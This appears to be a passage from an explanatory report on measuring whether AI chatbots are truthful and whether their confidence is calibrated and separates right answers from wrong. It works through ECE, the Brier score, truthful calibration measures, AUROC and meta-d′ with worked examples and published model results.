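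Full Fact then built a regular benchmark and reported its first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. For ten weeks, staff asked leading models the same questions every day. They graded the answers to 22 questions by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

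Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

As the title indicates, an answer could be wrong one day and right the next. A test run only on the Monday would have marked the answer correct, and a user who asked only on the Sunday would have had no sign that it was unstable. The benchmark's 22 questions are too few to rank models finely, but repeating them for about 70 days can show how stable each answer is. An outdated answer can also be the same every day, so stability alone does not show that an answer is correct.

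### What a truthfulness score cannot show

Chatbots' accuracy scores depend heavily on the questions. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. But *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, in a test that NPR, the American broadcaster, developed with NewsGuard. Three months earlier, researchers at Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Both the models and the questions changed between the first two tests, so the figures do not form a trend.

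Some test makers set the difficulty deliberately. For one of its question sets, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that were still challenging for models, which lowers every model's score. A system could score close to 100% on easy questions and still be unreliable on the hard cases where a user most needs to know if it is wrong.

A system can also avoid falsehoods by answering few questions. Suppose System B, which is 80% accurate and equally confident in everything, answers 50 questions picked at random and declines the other 950. It will make about 10 false statements, so by TruthfulQA's rule it is truthful on about 99% of the questions. Its confidence still doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. If Systems A, B and C answer every question, they have the same truthfulness score because they are equally accurate.

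A true answer also doesn't show that the system could have spotted a false one. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, used 600 queries to ask 16 models for the same facts in short questions and as part of longer ones. The answers often disagreed. In the longer responses, a run of wrong answers also made further wrong answers more likely. A model could correctly answer "When was Einstein born?" and still fail to give the same date when writing about his life, so its correct short answer doesn't show that it would notice a wrong date in the longer one.

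## Calibration: whether confidence matches how often a system is right

To check whether a system is calibrated, an office needs only a record of how confident the system was in each decision and whether the decision was right. The office doesn't have to settle what, if anything, the system believes.

Formally, let c be the confidence in a decision, and let y be 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it uses as a confidence,

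P(y = 1 | c = v) = v

In words, a decision with confidence v has a probability v of being right.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use a rain forecast to show why calibration is useful. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 0.1, and getting caught without one in the rain counts as a loss of 0.9. Carrying the umbrella minimizes the average loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone with a calibrated forecast can apply that rule as if the forecast were the true chance, and no other rule based on the forecast alone will do better. With an uncalibrated forecast, they would first have to work out how often it rains when the forecast is 10%.

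### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram compares confidence with accuracy at every level. To draw one:

1. Put decisions with similar confidence into groups, often called bins.
2. For each group, work out the average confidence and the share of decisions that were right.
3. Plot one point per group, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share right on the vertical axis.

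Points on the diagonal show calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Many diagrams include a bar chart of the group sizes, because a point based on five decisions is less reliable than one based on five hundred.

System A has three points, at 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45, all on the diagonal. System B has a single point at 0.80, also on the diagonal. System C has one point in the top right corner, for the 800 right decisions at 1.00, and another almost directly below it on the horizontal axis, for the 200 wrong decisions at 0.99.

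Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ wₖ × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here wₖ is group k's share of all decisions, aₖ is its accuracy and cₖ is its average confidence. The ECE is 0 for Systems A and B. For System C it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198.

So ECE ranks A and B equal and C last, but this ranking does not match how much each system's confidence scores would help an informed supervisor find the errors.

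### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, needs no groups. For N decisions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right decision at 0.95 adds a penalty of 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. System A's 600 decisions at that level add 28.5, its 200 at 0.70 add 42, and its 200 at 0.45 add 49.5. The total is 120 over 1,000 decisions, so A's Brier score is 0.120. B's is 0.160, and C's is 0.196, all of it from the 200 errors at 0.99. Lower is better, so the Brier score does separate A from B.

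In the earlier rain example, the honest forecaster had the lower average penalty, and this holds in general. Suppose a system believes that a decision has a probability q of being right, and reports a confidence of c. By its own lights, the penalty it should expect is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same whatever the system reports. The term before it is zero if c equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting a confidence above or below q raises the expected penalty. A scoring rule is "proper" if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and "strictly proper" if every other report has a higher one.

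Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, instead of its square, a system that believed q = 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1. It would do best by always claiming certainty. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, list the error rate as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls, so a forecaster who believes 51% has the same expected error rate whether they report 51% or 99%.

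The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is 4.6 for each of C's errors, compared with 1.6 for each of B's, and it would be infinite for an error at a confidence of 1.

### Murphy's decomposition

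In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. The algebra above gives the first step. Within a group of decisions that share a confidence cₖ and have an accuracy aₖ, the average penalty is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first sum is the miscalibration. The second depends on how mixed each group is, and it shrinks as the groups' accuracies move apart. If a is the accuracy over all decisions, the second sum equals a(1 − a) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)², and so

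Brier score = a(1 − a) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)²

or uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from that overall figure, so it is higher if the system sorts its decisions into some that are mostly right and others that are mostly wrong.

For all three systems, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160. System A's resolution is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.040.

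| System | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.196 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same three terms by scoring three sets of numbers: the forecaster's own numbers, the frequency actually observed for each of those numbers, and the overall frequency applied to every case. For System C, these sets score 0.196, 0 and 0.160. Miscalibration is how much better the second set scores than the first, which for C is the whole 0.196. Resolution is how much better the second set scores than the third.

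The uncertainty term makes the Brier score a poor guide to how well systems judge their own decisions when the systems differ in accuracy. A system that was right 99% of the time and gave every decision a confidence of 0.99 would score about 0.01, far better than A, but its confidence would be no more help than B's in finding the errors.

### Recalibration

If a system's confidence numbers are wrong in a consistent way, its operator can correct them. The simplest correction is a lookup table built from past decisions. For System C, the table would replace 0.99 with 0, and if C kept behaving the same way, its Brier score would fall to 0. The table would leave System B's 0.80 unchanged. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, state the general rule that a statistical correction can always repair reliability (their word for calibration) but cannot improve resolution.

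Real systems usually produce too many different confidences for a table, so operators fit a curve. Platt scaling takes the system's raw score s and computes

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αs + β))

where the operator chooses α and β to minimise the logarithmic score on decisions with known outcomes. Temperature scaling has a single parameter. A classifier computes a raw score for each option before converting the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all these scores by a number T first. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out and a T below 1 sharpens them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the neural networks of the time had become worse calibrated even as they became more accurate, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy as well as the simplest.

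Suppose an overconfident version of System A doubles A's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong), so that it reports 0.997, 0.845 and 0.401 where A reports 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45. The overconfident version's ECE is 0.067. Platt scaling with α = 1/2 and β = 0 halves the log-odds, which recovers A's confidences exactly and brings the ECE to 0.

Because the curve always rises, correcting the overconfidence does not change the order of the decisions. Any measure that depends only on the order, such as AUROC, therefore stays the same. A supervisor with time to reread 200 files would pick the same 200 before and after the correction.

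That holds for a fixed set of scores and a correction that depends on the score alone. Temperature scaling depends on the score alone when there are two options, but not always when there are more. For example, a system might assign four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 in one case, and 0.49, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 in another. It is slightly more confident in the first case. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.73, so it is now much more confident in the second, where no other option was close to the top one.

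With language models, the scores may not be fixed either. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and derived a confidence from the groups. Temperature affects which words a model picks, so changing it produced different answers and different groups. A well-chosen temperature improved discrimination as well as calibration. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the questions had short answers.

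### How grouping changes ECE

ECE depends on how decisions are grouped, so two people can compute different values from the same records. Suppose an update to System B makes it report 0.81 for each of its 800 right decisions and 0.79 for each of its 200 wrong ones. With ten groups of equal width, the boundary at 0.80 separates the right decisions from the wrong ones. The gap is 0.19 for the right decisions and 0.79 for the wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.31. With nine or eleven groups, all 1,000 decisions fall in the same group, which has an average confidence of 0.806 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the ECE is 0.006.

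The update changed each number by only 0.01 and made the system more informative, because anyone who learned the pattern could now find every error. Its Brier score improved from 0.160 to 0.154, but its ECE is worse than C's when calculated with ten groups.

Reliability diagrams are just as sensitive to the number of groups. Dimitriadis and colleagues took daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, from July to September 2016 and drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 groups. The three diagrams looked very different, and only the one with 10 groups had a sharp spike. Their alternative assumes only that rain should not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Where the data violate this assumption, an algorithm merges neighbouring forecasts until the violation is gone, so nobody has to choose the groups. For one of the forecasting systems at Niamey, the algorithm put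 all forecasts from 17% to 38% in one group, in which it rained 12.5% of the time.

Adding more groups does not solve this, because small groups are noisy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 1,000 decisions slightly different confidences, all very close to 0.80. If each decision forms its own group, the gap between confidence and outcome is about 0.2 for a right decision and 0.8 for a wrong one, so the ECE is about 0.32 when it should be 0. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes how too few groups understate the error by averaging it away, while too many overstate it. The paper's own measure compares decisions with neighbouring confidences, so it does not require choosing a number of groups.

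*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the number of groups used to calculate ECE can determine whether more accurate image classifiers look better or worse calibrated. Language models complicate grouping further because they often give round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's confidence ratings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, were mostly values such as 90, 95 and 100. Its ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 groups. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of groups and the rule for forming them, and a small difference between two systems may come from the grouping.

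### Distance from calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, define a system's distance from calibration without dividing cases into groups. It is the smallest average change to the system's reported confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated.

Changing every 0.81 and 0.79 to 0.80 would calibrate the updated System B, so its distance is at most 0.01. C's distance is 0.198, because calibrated confidences must average 0.80, the system's accuracy, and C's average 0.998. By this definition, the trivial update to B makes little difference, and C is still badly miscalibrated.

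*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the calibration distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, though good approximations exist. The distance also depends on which cases received which confidence, but evaluators often have only a list of confidences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues therefore look for measures that need only this list and still rise and fall with the distance.

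One of these is smooth calibration error. It multiplies the gap at each confidence level by a weight between −1 and 1, using the weights that make the weighted average as large as possible. With no other limits, each weight would be +1 or −1 to match the sign of its gap, and the result would be ECE. But similar confidences must have similar weights, so the weights at 0.79 and 0.81 can differ by at most 0.02. The updated System B's large but opposite gaps then nearly cancel, and its error is about 0.009.

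For practical use, Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other measures with the same advantage, Laplace kernel calibration error and interval calibration error. For people who need to keep ordinary groups, they suggest shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average group width to the result. Adding the width discourages the use of a few very wide groups.

### Measures that misreporting cannot improve

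A forecaster who knows the true chances can sometimes get a better calibration score by reporting different ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be applied to weather on a three-day cycle. The first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days, the forecaster says 50% 100 times. If it happens to rain on 55 of those days, the ECE is about 0.017.

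A strategic forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly 0. They say 50% for the first day. If that day is wet, they say 50% again for the second, although they know it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 0% for the second and 50% for the third, although they know the third will be wet. Each cycle then has two forecasts of 50%, one followed by rain and one not. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated because the forecaster withheld what they knew. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

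Researchers call a calibration measure "truthful" if forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by misreporting what they believe. Such a measure encourages honesty, but an honest forecaster may still be mistaken. The Brier score is truthful in this sense, but Haghtalab and colleagues do not count it as a calibration measure because it does not approach 0 for a calibrated forecaster. For example, someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25 no matter how many times it is flipped. Haghtalab and colleagues found that the existing measures that do approach 0, including ECE and smooth calibration error, all reward misreporting.

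They fix this by calculating smooth calibration error on a random selection of the days, where each day has a 50% chance of being included. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so it gains little by trying to cancel them. An honest forecaster's expected error is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable.

In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) removed the remaining incentive to misreport for forecasters who submit all their forecasts before seeing any outcomes. For each possible split point on the confidence scale, their measure adds up confidence minus outcome on each side, squares the two totals, adds them together and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The score is the average over all split points. Misreporting cannot improve the expected score, because it is the sum of one part that depends only on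 the true chances and another that is zero for an honest forecaster and never negative for anyone else. Systems A and B score 0, C scores 0.039, and the updated System B scores 0.001.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extended this work to choices among several options. They compared image classifiers by sorting predictions into 5 groups and then into 2,000. The trend between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the ordinary calibration error but not under their truthful versions. This suggests that ECE's instability and its reward for misreporting are related. With many groups, noise raises the measured error more for a forecaster who makes fine distinctions than for one who gives every case the same number.

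When outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run can be exactly truthful. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* by looking at runs of bad luck. Suppose ten fair coin tosses all come up tails, and the next ten tosses are certain to be heads. An honest forecaster would say 50% heads for each of the first ten tosses and 100% for each of the rest. But a forecaster who kept saying 50% would end with ten heads in twenty tosses and look perfectly calibrated. Ten tails in a row has a probability of only 1 in 1,024, though, and Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which the gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. For an office comparing a few systems, the choice of groups is likely to matter much more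 than this incentive to lie.

### Calibration without knowledge

Even an error-free measure of calibration would give System B the best possible score. Suppose A and B both decide to pay the same claim, A with a confidence of 0.45 and B with 0.80. Both systems can be calibrated without contradiction, as they are here, because 0.45 is the accuracy over 200 of A's decisions and 0.80 is the accuracy over all of B's. Neither number describes this claim alone. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not determine which group to use.

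B has to know its overall accuracy, but Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated over time, whatever the weather does, as long as they see each day's outcome before making the next forecast.

The method has to involve chance. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster picks partly at random, the opponent loses this advantage because they cannot predict the exact forecast.

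In a later survey, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a version of the result by treating forecasting as a game in which the forecaster loses points for miscalibration:

1. Suppose the opponent has to announce their strategy first, including the probabilities of any random choices.
2. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and report it, rounded to the nearest point on a fine scale. Over many days, the calibration error will be small.
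3. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could announce.
4. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, the forecaster must also have a single randomised strategy that does as well without the announcement.

Other tests of forecasts have the same problem. The survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that applies to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, provided someone who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass. A forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities can pass with the same probability by randomising forecasts in the right way.

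These theorems show that a good calibration record is not evidence of knowledge, but informed forecasts are still better than uninformed ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each sunny day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0 and 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% before rain and 25% before sun is miscalibrated, but scores 0.0625 and is clearly more useful than the one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

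They also show that an expert can become calibrated without giving up knowledge. If it has rained on 40% of the earlier days on which the expert said 70%, an assistant can announce 40% the next time the expert says 70%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the expert's miscalibration, even if the weather follows no stable pattern. The assistant needs no knowledge of weather forecasting, because the expert's forecasts already group the days.

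### Calibration within subgroups

Gopalan and Hu describe calibration in terms of what an observer could detect. If we replaced each real outcome in System B's list of confidences and outcomes with a random draw that has an 80% chance of "right", an observer who saw only the list could not tell the simulated version from the real one. An observer who also saw the claims might notice that the real errors mostly involved self-employed claimants.

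Multicalibration, an idea from 2018, takes account of this second observer. It requires a system to be calibrated both overall and within each of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 claims come from employees, and B gets 540 of them (90%) right. The other 400 come from self-employed people, and B gets 260 of them (65%) right. B's constant 0.80 is too low for employees and too high for self-employed people. To be calibrated within both groups, B would have to distinguish them, for example by reporting 0.90 for employees and 0.65 for self-employed people. Its resolution would then rise from 0 to 0.015, and its Brier score would improve from 0.160 to 0.145.

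This partly answers the objection that calibration is too easy. The more groups a system must be calibrated on, the more closely its confidence must reflect where its errors lie. Gopalan and Hu report that if the collection of groups is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor does well for many users at once, even if they weigh mistakes differently. The requirement also protects small groups. A predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over all patients but wrong for those with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect the average.

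The ignorant forecaster can also adapt to extra checks. In their survey, Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats two dry days and two wet ones. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but it fails a check of the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Another theorem in the survey shows that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy any list of such checks, even an infinite one, as long as the checks can be numbered. But to pass this check, its forecasts after two dry days have to approach 100%, and by then it is no longer ignorant, because it has learned the pattern from the record.

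Someone still has to choose the groups, and the available data limit the choice. In a group of 20 decisions with a confidence of 0.80, a calibrated system could easily get 14 or 18 right instead of 16, so the office could not tell a real fault from chance. A narrower group's accuracy would be more informative about a particular claim, but there would be fewer decisions from which to estimate it. A group that contained only that claim would have an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the office could not tell which without already knowing whether the decision was right.

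## Discrimination: whether confidence separates right from wrong

Discrimination is the degree to which a system's confidence is higher on its right decisions than on its wrong ones. It is the property closest to what people mean when they ask whether a system can tell when it is wrong. A supervisor needs this difference in confidence to find a system's errors, which is why good calibration does not help them find System B's.

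### Counting pairs

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. Pick one of the system's right decisions and one of its wrong ones at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right decision has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Systems A, B and C each have 800 right decisions and 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs. For System A, the count is:

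| Right decisions | Wrong decisions with lower confidence | Pairs won | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 at 0.95 | 170 | 96,900 | 17,100 |
| 140 at 0.70 | 110 | 15,400 | 8,400 |
| 90 at 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Total | | 112,300 | 35,400 |

System A's AUROC is (112,300 + 17,700) ÷ 160,000 = 0.8125. System B ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random numbers. System C ranks every pair correctly, so its AUROC is 1 despite its poor calibration. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so C's gap between 0.99 and 1.00 counts as much as a larger one would.

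The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The curve plots the share of right decisions that reach a confidence threshold against the share of wrong decisions that do, using each confidence level in turn as the threshold. For System A, those shares are 71% and 15% at a threshold of 0.95, and 89% and 45% at 0.70. The area under the line through these points is again 0.8125.

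A simpler measure would be how often a system correctly judges whether its own answer is right, but an accurate system can score well by always judging that it is. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessments were correct 91% of the time, the best result of three commercial models. It would have scored 93% by always answering yes, because it got 93% of the questions right. The published rates imply that it answered yes for about 88% of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for only about 53%, even though its self-assessments were correct less often overall, at 82%.

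A system that always answers yes has an AUROC of 0.5, so this objection doesn't apply to AUROC. But a value above 0.5 can depend on very few decisions. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 in small models that gave 87% to 97% of their answers the highest confidence rating. An operator could use those ratings to flag a few doubtful answers, but not to tell right from wrong among the rest.

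### Easy and impossible questions

Suppose a fourth system, D, decides whether to pay or refuse 1,000 claims. In 600 of them the rules are clear, and D gets them all right. In the other 400, the documents needed to decide are missing, so D guesses and gets 200 right. It gives each clear claim a confidence of 1 and each of the others 0.5.

Like the other systems, D is 80% accurate. It is also calibrated. It gives the correct decision higher confidence in 600 × 200 = 120,000 pairs and equal confidence in the other 40,000, so its AUROC is 0.875, higher than A's. But all its errors are among the 400 claims with missing documents, where its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Achieving this AUROC only requires detecting missing documents, which a clerk could do without seeing D's decisions.

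D's AUROC depends largely on the mix of claims. It would be 0.97 with 900 clear claims and 100 impossible ones, but 0.5 with only impossible claims. D is the same in both cases, so AUROCs from different sets of questions are not comparable.

The system with the higher AUROC also isn't always more helpful. A supervisor with time to reread 200 files would find 110 errors in System A's least confident group, but only about 100 in 200 of System D's doubtful files.

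Recognising hard cases helps the office decide which ones to send to a person, but not which of several answers to the same question to choose. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each, in which AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. This happens if, for instance, nine answers to the first question and one to the second are right, and the answers to the first all have the same confidence while those to the second all have the same lower confidence. The paper therefore reports a separate within-question AUROC, averaged over the questions that have both right and wrong answers.

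### Signal detection theory

AUROC also tends to rise with skill, even if every question is equally hard. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) sets out the theory for a choice between two options.

For example, a decision-maker must either pay or refuse each claim. Each claim produces internal evidence, x, in the decision-maker. x follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of d′/2 for claims that should be paid and −d′/2 for claims that should be refused, with the same spread in both cases. The decision-maker pays if x is above a criterion, c. The two distributions overlap, so some decisions are wrong.

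The distance between the two means, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures skill at the decision itself. The unit is the standard deviation of either distribution. We can calculate d′ and c from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of payable claims that the system pays, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-payable claims that it pays. For a given proportion, the function z gives the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. A system that pays 84% of the payable claims and 16% of the others has z-values of 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. If its threshold for paying rises, the rates might fall to 69% and 7%. c rises to 0.5, but d′ stays at 2 because the system distinguishes the two kinds of claim as well as before.

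In the model, confidence is the distance between x and the criterion. When x is far from the criterion, the decision is unlikely to be wrong. An ideal observer bases both its decision and its confidence on the same x, with no loss of information between the two. In Maniscalco and Lau's example, d′ is 2, c is 0, and the observer is highly confident whenever x is more than 1 away from c, which happens in 59% of its right decisions and 14% of its wrong ones. A stricter standard for high confidence would lower both percentages, but they would stay on a curve determined by d′ and c.

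So skill limits how well even an ideal observer can judge its own decisions. If the two options are equally common, c is 0 and the confidence scale is fine enough, the model gives:

| d′ | Accuracy | Ideal observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A system with an AUROC of 0.66 might therefore be using all the evidence it has, while a more skilled system with an AUROC of 0.80 might be leaving some unused.

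### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure that takes skill into account. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. It is in the same units as d′, so the two can be divided:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

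Suppose a system has a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either option, but is highly confident in 45% of its right decisions and 22% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce those percentages, so meta-d′ is 1 and the M-ratio is 0.5. The confidence ratings therefore reflect half the evidence available for the decisions. With more than two levels of confidence, software searches for the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable.

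In simulated decisions from *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017), adding random noise to the evidence after the decision but before the confidence rating lowered the M-ratio to about 0.64 and left d′ at 2.0. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer learns something between deciding and rating, such as that they pressed the wrong button. In Maniscalco and Lau's original experiment, a visual task, people came close to the ideal, but their shortfall was statistically significant.

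An office choosing a system for its claims may care more about AUROC, because it benefits from good self-judgement whatever the cause. The M-ratio matters more to a developer, who needs to know whether confidence ratings can be improved without first making the system better at the task.

### Three language models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean used the M-ratio to compare GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative (the sentiment task mentioned earlier), whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each conversation contained one sentence, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

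| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.63 |
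| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are well above 0 but below 1, so the confidence ratings carried information about which answers were wrong, though every model lost some of the available information when it rated its confidence. DeepSeek was the best of the three at telling speech from writing, but the worst at judging its own answers on that task.

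DeepSeek's M-ratio hardly changed between the sentiment and missing-word tasks, but its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57. On its own, that fall would suggest that DeepSeek had nearly lost the ability to recognise its errors. The missing-word task was much harder for it, so it had less evidence from which to judge its answers. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

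AUROC and M-ratio can give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). When Servajean and Servajean compared different models on the same task, though, the two measures mostly agreed.

AUROC also depends on how a model uses the rating scale. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 on missing words would have an AUROC of about 0.64 on a fine scale, but Mistral's was 0.55. This is probably because the models did not use the full scale outside the sentiment task, and Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings.

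These tasks are short and artificial, and developers have since released newer models. Servajean and Servajean also warn that a different confidence scale, or a separate prompt for the rating, might change the results. Their claims are about how well the ratings predict errors, not whether the models really monitor themselves.

### When one kind of error is costly

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean tested whether the models adjust their decisions to risk, without asking for confidence ratings. They told the models in some prompts that giving one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious decision-maker would then require stronger evidence for that answer, which would show up as a shift in the criterion c.

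GPT-5 shifted in the appropriate direction in every comparison. On the sentiment task, c was 0.25 with no mention of risk, 0.93 when one answer was risky and −0.63 when the other was. If d′ stayed at 3.24, the rise from 0.25 to 0.93 means that GPT-5 gave the risky answer in about 76% of the cases where that answer was right, down from 91%, and in 0.5% of the cases where it was wrong, down from 3%.

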